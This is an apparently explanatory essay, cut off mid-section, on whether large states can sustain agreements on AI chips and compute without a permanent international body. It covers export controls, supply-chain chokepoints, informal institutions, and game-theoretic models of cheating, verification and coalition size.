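# Agreements among large states on AI chips and computing power without a permanent international body

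## What is to be governed, by whom, and without which institutions

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. They measure it in operations, the individual calculations a machine performs, or more roughly in numbers of AI chips, the specialised processors that fill large data centres. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China, and some of its allies have restricted sales of the machines for making them. Researchers have also proposed treaties under which states would limit or report their own compute. No international organisation has authority over any of this. Large states instead deal with one another through summits, declarations, national rules that they try to align, and informal contacts between officials. It is unclear whether such loose arrangements can produce lasting agreements, and this depends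 partly on the unusual industry that makes the chips.

### Why compute, and where it comes from

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Chips are physical objects, and a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. The buildings that house them need heavy cooling and power supplies, which makes them hard to hide. One estimate cited in the paper put the number of data centres of 100 megawatts or more at only about 140 in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting the network cable. Officials can count chips and check their performance on a specification sheet. Very few firms can make them, because the machinery took decades and billions of dollars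 to develop.

Algorithms are hard to restrict because anyone can copy one at almost no cost once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may restrict it.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that controlling compute has limits. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and scattered copies of a trained model can run on modest hardware. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chains. Rival supply chains are probably the most serious problem for a lasting agreement, because using concentrated supply as leverage encourages others to end that concentration.

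The supply chain has roughly six stages. Design firms, above all Nvidia in the United States, draw up the circuits. Lithography machines print the circuits on silicon with light. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The previous generation, immersion DUV, uses deep ultraviolet light. Fabrication plants, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan, use these machines to turn silicon wafers into processors. Three firms supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits beside the processor. Packaging joins processor and memory into one working unit. Data centres house thousands of the finished chips, and cloud companies rent out their use.

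A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one state can block the product. Akimitsu's preprint *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures concentration across the whole chain on a single scale. It found modest concentration among cloud companies and model developers, and severe concentration in packaging, lithography and the refining of minerals such as gallium. No country holds all the chokepoints. This is central to Park's *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026), which argues that the United States cannot slow China's progress much unless Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands cooperate.

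### Export controls

An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs such controls for the US Commerce Department, imposed a licence requirement on sales of high-end AI chips to China. Officials presume they will refuse applications, so *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the measure as a licence requirement that works in practice as a ban. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips that fell outside the rule but that the bureau judged nearly as good for training. A year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to a much larger set of chips.

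US officials can require a licence even for an unlisted item if the buyer is named on a blacklist known as the Entity List, or if the item is for a use such as advanced chipmaking. They can also require one for the help that US citizens give a foreign plant.

Ordinary export controls apply to goods leaving the country that imposes them. A foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology, or with equipment that itself derives from US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists several variants, each covering a particular combination of US input, foreign product, and destination or party. In December 2024 the Bureau added new controls on high-bandwidth memory, together with new foreign direct product rules. CSIS reads them as restricting a South Korean firm's sales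 to China of memory made in South Korea, with a possible exemption if South Korea adopts equivalent controls.

That offer of an exemption shows how the rule works in diplomacy. If an ally declines to control its exports, Washington may control them itself, and no ally has comparable power over American firms.

### The states concerned

The United States leads in chip design and has the widest legal reach, but it depends on others for lithography, fabrication and much of its memory. China is the main target of the controls and also a large customer of the firms they bind. It refines most of the critical minerals and has prepared the legal means to respond. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws on economic security since 2020, and newer regulations let Beijing blacklist foreign buyers and apply controls beyond its borders.

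Three smaller suppliers have influence out of proportion to their size: the Netherlands through lithography, Taiwan through fabrication, and South Korea through memory. Japan, a large economy, is also a supplier, and in 2023 it began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. EU law allows a member state to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, but the Union itself cannot require controls on chip technology, so the Dutch government decides on ASML's exports. India matters because of its size, as a market and as a place to build data centres, although it holds none of the chokepoints described above.

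A state's outside option is what it gets if talks fail, and it sets the least the state will accept in an agreement. A government that can buy chips elsewhere or make them at home can hold out for better terms. Each improvement in China's own chipmaking therefore raises the minimum it will accept. The outside option of a supplier such as the Netherlands includes whatever Washington would do to Dutch exports without Dutch agreement.

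### What states might agree on

Under the heading of AI and compute, governments can negotiate about three quite different things.

Large states can agree on shared standards, such as common tests for dangerous capabilities or a common way to count training compute, and on warning one another when an AI system causes serious harm. They want broadly the same outcome, and none of them has to give up chips or sales. A government might still keep quiet about an accident that embarrasses it.

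Suppliers can also agree to restrict sales to an outside country without its consent, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan do with chipmaking tools for China. The difficulty is keeping the suppliers together, because each gives up revenue and one that keeps selling can make the others' restrictions ineffective. Park reports that some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo worried about provoking Beijing and about Japanese firms that rely heavily on Chinese customers.

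Mutual limits between rivals would make that outsider a party to the agreement. For example, the United States and China might each cap the size of training runs if the other did the same. Neither would trust the other to comply, so the agreement would depend heavily on verification, the means by which states check that others keep an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals for compute as still conceptual or in early negotiation, and as dependent on technical devices, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough.

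Evidence about one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. Ten years of punctual incident notices would be little help in judging whether the same governments could cap their training runs. Joint controls and mutual limits may also conflict, because China could be expected to want suppliers to lift their controls against it, among other things, in exchange for restraint. Those controls may equally be the reason China agrees to negotiate.

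### A ladder of institutions

Most of these agreements would be plurilateral. In the standard legal sense, a plurilateral agreement has more than two parties but lacks the widespread membership of a multilateral treaty (*Plurilateralism*, 2025). Trade specialists often use the word more narrowly, for a deal on one sector among some members of a larger framework. Their usual model is the 1997 agreement that ended tariffs on information technology, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) calls the first plurilateral agreement of the World Trade Organization. Compute has no such framework, so the broad sense fits better. A two-party deal is not plurilateral, but it could become the core of a plurilateral one, which is partly why the dialogue on AI between the United States and China matters.

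The institutional arrangements that might support such an agreement range from less to more formal. The least formal is parallel national rules, where each government sets its own rules while taking account of what the others do. The Netherlands and Japan did this in 2023, when they introduced controls under existing national law after a reported three-way deal with Washington. A joint declaration, such as the US-led Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains, adds a public text without legal force.

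The next level is a contact point, which looks after the group's papers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's diplomatic mission in Vienna distributes the documents, maintains the official record and announces the meetings, according to the group's *Is the NSG a Formal Intergovernmental Organisation?*, which concludes that it is not one.

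The next level up is a body with a small secretariat, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has an office and a few staff in Vienna. It coordinates controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. Its 42 participating states include the United States, Russia, Japan, India, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not China or Taiwan. They agree on common control lists by consensus, normally once a year, under a chair that rotates annually (South Korea for 2026) (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2025). Each government then decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The founding terms also rule out measures directed against any one state, which is one reason Washington pursued its controls on China through a smaller group.

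The highest level of institution is an organisation with inspectors. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff visit nuclear sites and report what they find. Proposals for AI include an agency modelled on it.

A permanent body is a standing organisation with its own staff and delegated powers. An agreement without one has at most a small secretariat, like the Wassenaar Arrangement's, which supports the members' meetings while the members keep the decisions. No outside authority can compel a member to keep its word, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it, given how the others will respond if it does not.

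Real institutions often don't fit neatly into a single level of formality. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, describe a spectrum from tacit norms through communiqués and informal groups to formal organisations, and they argue that no sharp line divides it. This is partly because formality has several elements, and a group can have some without the others, such as a treaty without a secretariat or the reverse. A group can also use a secretariat set up for another body. The GATT, the agreement that governed much of world trade from 1947, had no secretariat of its own for 47 years and used one planned for a trade organisation that was never created. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, listed 149 informal organisations and recorded another 235 borderline cases.

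They count only groups with neither a treaty nor a secretariat, which is stricter than requiring that a group have no delegated powers. On a strict reading, they would exclude Wassenaar because it has an office in Vienna, although the staff there cannot order a member to do anything. Statistics on "informal" organisations therefore cover a somewhat different set of groups from arrangements without a permanent body.

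### What it means for an agreement to last

An agreement can last in three senses. It survives if it still exists and its members still meet. Its members comply if they do what they promised. It has an effect if they behave differently than they would have without it.

Suppose six states sign an accord on data centres, each promising to notify the others within ninety days of opening any site above 100 megawatts. Ten years later, the ministers still meet every spring, the chair still rotates, and every notice has arrived on time. The accord has survived and its members have fully complied, but it has not changed how much any government builds or where. Nor have governments learned anything new from the notices, because each site had already appeared in company announcements and planning files.

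The three tests require different evidence. A list of meetings is enough to check survival, which is what Vabulas and Snidal mean when they call informal organisations durable. Checking compliance requires verification, or at least honest reporting. Effect is the hardest to establish because it requires an estimate of what the members would have done anyway, and perfect compliance may only mean that the promise required little of them. An agreement that holds back a dangerous purchase for three years and then collapses can do well on effect and badly on survival. For the control of compute, the durability that matters is how long an arrangement keeps changing what its members do. By that measure the data-centre accord has not been durable at all, because ten years of punctual meetings have not changed its members' behaviour.

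## Theory: when an agreement holds without an enforcer

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives conditions under which an agreement is self-enforcing. A common testing standard meets these conditions much more easily than a cap on training does.

### Standards and caps

Suppose two states want to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and each can use method A or method B. Each can rely on the other's results only if both use the same method. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Once both states use A, nobody has to monitor them, because a state that switches to B on its own can no longer rely on the other's results and gains nothing, even if it would have preferred B from the start.

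A cap on the size of training runs is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The payoffs below are invented, with state A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Two states that faced this choice only once would both cheat and get 1 each.

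Sharing incident warnings can be a prisoner's dilemma, because each state is tempted to hide its own accidents. Agreeing on a standard reporting form does not remove that temptation.

Political scientists in the 1980s sorted international problems into these two types. Arthur Stein, for example, classed the US-Soviet arms talks as a prisoner's dilemma and air-traffic conventions as a coordination problem. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that almost every negotiation involves both difficulties. States must first agree on one of many possible agreements, which they rank differently, and then keep it. Even the choice between methods A and B involves some bargaining, because each government may favour the test that suits its own companies.

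### How soon cheating has to come to light

States deal with one another repeatedly, so a state that cheats today can suffer for it later. Let T be the payoff from cheating while the other side complies, R the payoff to each when both comply, and P the payoff to each when neither complies. In the table these are 5, 3 and 1. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff that arrives a period later. A patient government has a δ close to 1. Suppose that each state complies until it discovers cheating and then never complies again, and that cheating takes k periods to discover.

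A state that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A state that cheats gets T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains per period by cheating undetected, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls once the other side finds out. With the numbers in the table, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. If discovery takes one period, δ has to be at least 0.5, which even a rather impatient government would satisfy. If it takes four periods, δ has to be at least about 0.84.

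Governments also have to allow for the chance that the relationship ends, perhaps because an election brings in an opponent of the deal or the technology changes. If the relationship has an 85 per cent chance of surviving each period, and what follows its end does not depend on who cheated, a state with a discount factor of 0.95 behaves as if its discount factor were 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81.

| Periods until discovery (k) | Smallest discount factor that sustains the deal | 0.81 (unrounded, 0.8075) to the power k | Does the deal hold? |
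|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.43 | No |

The deal is hard to sustain mainly because the relationship might collapse. If the relationship were certain to continue, a discount factor of 0.95 would sustain the deal even if cheating stayed hidden for 13 periods. Permanent punishment is the harshest response available in this game, so a deal that it cannot sustain would also fail under any milder threat.

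The supply chain affects the calculation through P, a state's outside option. If better chipmaking at home raises P from 1 to 2, the fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the same two governments have to discover cheating within one period instead of three. A state with few alternatives has more to lose from a breakdown, so the other side can wait longer between checks.

Fearon derived the same condition for a model in continuous time and used it to examine unequal deals. If the agreement in the example gave one state 4 per period and the other 2, instead of 3 each, the favoured state would comply even if discovering cheating took six periods. The other state would cheat unless discovery took only one period, so the agreement would hold only if cheating were discovered that quickly. Fearon added that a state which suffers badly without an agreement will accept worse terms. States that control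 a concentrated supply can therefore ask for more, up to the point where the buyer would rather cheat.

The formula assumes that both sides return to equal terms once cheating is discovered, which is especially doubtful for AI. A state that had secretly trained more powerful systems for several periods might keep its lead. If that lead were worth 3 or more per period even after the other side stopped complying, the cheater would do at least as well after discovery as if it had complied, and no discount factor below 1 would be high enough to deter cheating. Fearon made the general point that retaliation can become ineffective when today's gains shift future bargaining power. This possibility calls for models built specifically for AI.

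The arms-control history in Fearon's article fits the emphasis on detection fairly well. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, and the United States argued that no disarmament agreement could be enforced without them. The two sides first bargained seriously in the early 1960s, over nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Each could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing and could resume its own in response, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963. Reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles. Whether anything comparable could reveal an AI training run is an engineering question.

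The difficulty of detecting violations may not fully explain the failure to reach an agreement. Some historians whom Fearon cites think American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms build-up anyway, and that inspection gave them a respectable reason to refuse an agreement.

### Why voluntary coalitions tend to be small

When more than two states could join an agreement, a government can also stay out. It breaks no promise by declining to sign, and it may benefit from other states' restraint without restraining itself. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* is one of several works that distinguish a state's incentives to join, remain and comply, and it treats all three as necessary for deep cuts in emissions.

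*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows how the temptation to stay out limits membership. In the simplest version of the model, a state that restrains itself gives up c, and its restraint gives a benefit b to every state, itself included. A state acting alone loses, because c is greater than b. If k members restrain themselves, each gets kb − c, so they break even when k equals c/b and gain when k is larger. Barrett's stable coalition is the smallest group whose members gain, so its size is the first whole number above c/b.

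One of his examples has five states, with c = 4 and b = 3. Since c/b is 1.33, two states sign. Each of them gets 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, while each of the three outsiders gets 6. Neither member wants to leave, because the other would then stop restraining itself and both would get nothing. No outsider wants to join, because it would get 5 instead of 6. If all five restrained themselves, each would get 11.

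The model allows large coalitions, but only where they achieve little. With c = 149 and b = 1, a coalition of 150 states is stable, and each member gives up 149 to get 150, a net gain of 1. Barrett concluded that states are least able to sustain full cooperation where they have most to gain from it.

Barrett argues that a threat to punish cheats severely works only if governments would want to carry it out, because they can always meet again and agree to forgive. Take three states with the same costs and benefits, c = 4 and b = 3. One has cheated and now restrains itself to make amends, while the other two withhold their own restraint as a punishment. These two get 3 each, but they would get 5 each by forgiving the cheat and resuming full cooperation, so they forgive. A state that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply. With only two states the threat is believable, because the injured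 one gets 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving.

Actual treaties tend to be much bigger than this. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that the average environmental agreement has 25 members and that more than three quarters have over five. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2021) finds that coalitions can be large and can grow over time if the members cooperate only partially. The two sets of results are compatible because many states may sign an agreement that requires little of them. Such an agreement may change their behaviour as little as the hypothetical data-centre accord, whose members file their notices on time.

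Barrett's assumption that states are identical also fits compute poorly. If a few countries hold most of the advanced chips, a coalition of two or three could cover most large training runs. Its small size would not matter much at first, but it would matter later if developers moved their training to countries outside the coalition.

Joint export controls differ from the agreements in Barrett's model, where the benefit grows steadily with each member. A control on a product with three suppliers may achieve nothing until all three restrict their sales. Suppose each gives up sales worth 4 and gains security worth 6 if the buyer gets nothing. When all three restrict sales, each is 2 better off. A supplier that resumes sales recovers the 4 but loses the 6, so it has no reason to leave unless it can also take enough of its rivals' customers. But if a supplier expects another to sell, it would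 be giving up revenue for nothing. This is a coordination problem with a good outcome and a bad one. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar change in climate policy if each nation would prefer to do its part once most others had committed.

Now suppose one of the three values the security benefit at only 3. Membership then gives it a net loss of 1, so it leaves and the control collapses. The other two would together pay it up to 4 to stay, so a reluctant supplier can demand far more than its actual loss. Its position is stronger when there are fewer suppliers. The United States can also use a foreign direct product rule to make leaving expensive, which reduces what the supplier can demand.

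When export controls at one stage of the supply chain are enough to block production, each supplier government is also tempted to let another bear the cost of imposing them. If Dutch lithography controls were enough to stop a Chinese plant from making advanced chips, for example, Japanese firms could keep selling it other machines without undoing the effect.

### Chip access as a reason to join

States can enlarge a coalition by giving members something that outsiders cannot have. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that stay out. Without such a penalty, ten identical countries in his model would form five pairs, and their average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. A relatively low tariff brought high participation if the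 agreed carbon price was $50 or less. If every other country joined and the tariff was 2 per cent, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by staying out.

Barrett's example of five states shows the effect. An outsider facing a coalition of two gets 6 by staying out and 5 by joining. If membership also brings a good worth 2 to each member, the outsider gets 7 by joining. The same calculation applies to the fourth and fifth states, so all five join. In general, a state joins when b plus the value of the members' good exceeds c, however many members there already are.

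The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it. Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free riders, but he notes that the benefits of a ban were large enough for every industrial country to want one regardless of what others did. The harder tasks were to bring in poorer countries and to prevent production from moving to non-members. An agreement to cap AI training would depend more on such a threat than the Montreal Protocol did.

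Access to advanced chips could replace the tariff. States that accepted the agreed limits would be able to buy them, and others would not. Nordhaus gives four conditions for a successful club, and the case for chips is uneven:

- Members need a resource they can share. Two buyers cannot use the same chip, so what members would share is the right to buy, and its value depends on nobody outside the club selling an equivalent.
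- Each member has to gain after paying its dues. A country that wants data centres and has no chip industry might well accept limits on training in return for a secure supply.
- Members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves. Governments can refuse licences while chokepoints last, but a refused sale costs the supplier money, whereas the tariffs in Nordhaus's model benefit the countries that impose them. The cost is low while demand exceeds supply, because the manufacturer can sell the same chip to a member.
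- Nobody should want to leave. This becomes less likely as members learn to make their own chips, or once they have bought enough to keep them going for several years.

Reserving chip access for members of a club works best when advanced chips are scarce, a few allied states control them, and buyers need regular replacements. Exclusion encourages buyers to develop other suppliers, as Sastry and colleagues warned, so a club that relies on it may weaken its own position. A penalty for staying out persuades a state to join only if the club would admit that state. Export controls meant only to hold China back may serve other purposes, but they cannot persuade China to join. For that, they would need to come with terms on which China could obtain the chips.

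National chip quotas would also be hard to keep stable. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that decide by majority how to divide a surplus of 300. If they start with 100 each, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and some other majority can always overturn that division too. He preferred a single carbon price partly because it leaves less to divide. By the same reasoning, one reporting threshold for all training runs might be more stable than a list of national allowances, although it would suit some states better than others.

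### Agreeing on terms

Patience makes an agreement easier to keep, but Fearon argued that it can also make one harder to reach. In his model, two states prefer different deals, though each would accept either deal over none. Neither gives way at first, and both are worse off for every year without a deal. The state that holds out longer gets its preferred terms for as long as the agreement lasts. A government that cares about the distant future and expects the deal to last therefore has more reason to hold out.

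In the equilibria where delay occurs, the average time to agreement is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here the two states share benefits worth 1 a year, and one state's share is x under its better deal and y under its worse one. Having no deal costs the two states c₁ and c₂ a year, and r is the yearly discount rate, which is low for patient governments. Fearon's own example uses x = 1, y = 0, costs of 5 for each state and a discount rate of 10 per cent. The average wait for an agreement is then one year, with a 63 per cent chance of agreement within that time. If the discount rate is 5 per cent instead, the average wait doubles to two years. If the rate stays at 10 per cent but the costs of having no deal fall from 5 to 1, the average wait rises to five years. Better outside options can therefore prolong the talks as well as raise the least that a state will accept.

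The delay depends partly on Fearon's assumption that states cannot settle on terms between their two positions. He acknowledged that when negotiators can make any offer and know how much the other side needs a deal, standard models produce immediate agreement. With private information, long delays are possible but not certain. His historical evidence is suggestive. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States should not be "cheaply relinquished". Once satellites had made the 1972 missile agreements verifiable, the main obstacles were disagreements over which weapons to count and what levels to set.

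The same reasoning could delay limits on compute. If officials in Washington expect export controls to widen the American lead, and officials in Beijing expect China to make its own advanced chips before long, both have a reason to wait for better terms. Both could go on expecting better terms for years, even though they cannot both be right.

Governments may also delay agreeing on shared standards, since a test method can favour one country's companies for a long time. But the stakes are usually smaller, and a government can often recognise two methods at once. In talks among suppliers, a state that holds out risks the others going ahead without it. Fearon cites the talks on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the European single market, in which France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area when negotiations with Britain stalled. Such a threat has little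 force against a state whose participation is essential to the agreement. The Netherlands has the only maker of EUV machines, so its government can hold out in talks on lithography when most others could not.

Deadlines help negotiators reach an agreement if they believe the deadlines are real. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made their key concessions just before the US administration's authority to negotiate ran out. A short-term agreement should also be easier to conclude, because less depends on its terms. But if its members do not expect to renew it, they have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

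### Informal agreements and what institutions add

A government that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argued that informal agreements are useful because their status is more ambiguous than a treaty's. They let governments avoid a visible national pledge and a fight over ratification, and they are quicker to conclude and easier to revise or abandon. Governments can also use them for major issues, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

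Abbott and Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), divided formality into three elements: how binding the obligations are, how precise they are, and how much authority the parties delegate to someone else to interpret and apply them. Reducing any of these makes the law softer. Governments accept hard law when they need credible promises, but it limits their freedom of action, especially if they delegate authority. Soft law is attractive when they are unsure how an arrangement will work out, and it lets states with different aims compromise.

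The choice directly affects the repeated game. Suppose breaking a public treaty damages a state's reputation enough to lower its payoff from 1 to 0 in every period after discovery. The required fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the training cap that failed with a delay of four periods now holds, because 0.8075 to the fourth power is about 0.43, which exceeds 0.4. Making a promise politically easier to abandon also makes it easier to break. This hardly matters for a common test method, which members have no wish to leave, but it could decide whether a cap on training holds.

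Uncertainty about the technology, however, favors an informal agreement. A treaty's threshold for training compute might soon be out of date as algorithms improve, whereas ministers could change an informal threshold at their next meeting. Abbott and Snidal's separate elements suggest combining a binding duty to report with a softer technical annex that officials revise. Supplier governments might also prefer informality because they can change their own licensing rules in parallel without announcing publicly that they are acting together against a large customer.

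Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is the classic account of why governments set up shared rules and institutions that cannot force anyone to comply. As Fearon summarises, they spread information about what members are doing, which makes cheating easier to spot and a good reputation more valuable. Agreed rules make it clear what counts as cheating. Regular dealings over several issues give members more future cooperation to lose. They also make bargaining easier, because a government can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

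In the formula, better information reduces k, and a regular relationship raises the chance of survival from one period to the next. Neither automatically requires a permanent body. A written rule can define a reportable training run, and a rotating chair can call meetings. To verify the missile agreements of the 1970s, each superpower relied largely on its own satellites. Checking compliance is harder when it means sending people or equipment into another country. Nikita Khrushchev compared inspectors to a mouse let into a room with cheese, which would take the cheese whatever anyone promised. A government that suspects its rival's inspectors of spying might be more willing to admit international staff, or it might suspect them too.

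Fearon thought that this literature had paid too little attention to bargaining. Governments may fight harder over an institution's initial rules the stronger and more permanent they expect it to be. Once the institution exists, it can ease later negotiations by supplying precedents and making failure more embarrassing. This gives some support to starting with a modest arrangement for compute, but such an arrangement may never acquire the power to verify compliance with a training cap.

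### What the models cannot settle

Nobody has measured the payoffs in these examples for any actual government. A small change in them, or in the chance that a relationship survives, is enough to make a stable deal unstable. The discount factor is almost as hard to measure. Fearon could not measure it directly, so he used the expected length of an agreement as a rough substitute. The formulas therefore help identify which facts matter most, but they give poor estimates of how many years an agreement on compute would last.

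Repeated games also have too many solutions. If states are patient enough, both full cooperation and permanent defection can be equilibria. Barrett observed that a game played once cannot explain why countries ever cooperate, but repeating it indefinitely leaves unexplained why they sometimes don't. He narrows the range of equilibria by requiring that members have no wish to renegotiate, but this assumes that diplomats find every agreement that would benefit all members.

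Simple versions of the theory treat each state as a single decision-maker that knows for certain whether the other has cheated. In practice, an export licence may reflect a dispute between ministries, and an ambiguous power reading from a data centre may lead to a false accusation. If a false accusation ended cooperation permanently, an agreement could collapse even though nobody had broken it. More forgiving rules reduce that danger but also do less to deter deliberate cheating.

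The historical record also makes it hard to choose between the theories. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes pointed out that states generally keep their treaties with little use of sanctions, and attributed this to a norm of compliance. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states mostly sign agreements that require little of them. Barrett found that in the basic version of his model a norm of compliance would not enlarge the coalition, because states could still decline to join.

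Fearon also argued that governments have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect cheating to go undetected, so they may not negotiate at all, or may issue a vague text for other political purposes. The talks that historians can study are therefore mostly those in which enforcement already looked possible. A vague declaration on AI is also hard to interpret. Governments may have signed it because they had given up on anything enforceable, or because they were still working out how to verify something stronger.

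## Formal models of agreements on AI

Unlike the repeated game, five recent models of AI competition allow for one side gaining a lead that the other never closes. All five have only two players, which represent great powers such as the United States and China.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop the research that makes AI more capable, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly resumed research on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of compliance, the gap in capability would be the same, but the follower's larger stock of chips would let it close the gap in 5.74 months. The leader would then have less than half as long to discover a breach and respond.

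The game covers a single review of the agreement. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower refuses, an open race begins. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. Monitoring detects a secret programme at random times, at an average rate of m findings a month. A country that learns of the breach within its response window of w months restarts its own research, which returns both to an open race. If it learns later than that, the country that cheated keeps its advantage permanently.

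Gan assigns a value of 1 to national survival and 4 to strategic control, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks away and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. In the previous section's notation, which differs from Gan's, mutual compliance is worth R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 and an open race is worth P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. A successful breakout is worth T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and the other country gets S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

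The agreement has to pass two tests. Cheating must not pay, so the chance of discovery in time, 1 − e^(−mw), has to be at least (T − R)/(T − P). This is the same fraction as in the repeated game, and here it equals 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. The monitoring must also cost each country no more than it gains by avoiding a race, which is R − P. If a unit of m costs each country η, some level of monitoring passes both tests when

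ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w ≤ (R − P)/η.

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that either country will accept. Gan sets η at 27, so the right side is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At month 24 the left side is 0.383/5.74, or 0.067. That much monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 1.80, to 0.70. Racing would give each country 1.0, so neither would agree to continue.

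| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The two sides of the condition are equal when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause remains for the game to apply. If it cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. With a one-month delay in restarting research, the agreement would hold only until month 14.8.

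With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a follower that cheated anyway at the start of the pause would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 10 per cent would require more than three times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for.

Chip supply affects how long such a pause can last. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost no pause could begin. If China demanded free access to advanced chips in exchange for a pause, granting it would shorten the window in which the United States could respond to a breach. A joint freeze on new chips should help, because that window shrinks only as compute grows. Gan treats compute growth as given and does not model a freeze, but finds that compute doubling every three months instead of every six would bring the last date forward to month 10.9.

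The result depends on the assumption that a follower gains a decisive advantage just by passing the level at which the leader froze. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited the full three years would move ahead, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. If only that level mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

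### Trading knowledge for restraint

A laggard might accept second place if the leader made it worthwhile. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) examines a pact in which the laggard gives up one line of technology and the leader shares other knowledge in return.

In each period of the game, both states decide whether to do research. A state that does so gives up 1 unit of payoff and has a fixed chance of making a discovery and a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states. Discoveries bring ordinary benefits, which the states split once both have the same knowledge. A discovery at the frontier may also be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a benefit and the loser a loss in every later period. At the end of each period, the more advanced state can share some of what it knows.

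Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the pact, cooperation ends permanently and both act as they would have without it. While the pact lasts, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents.

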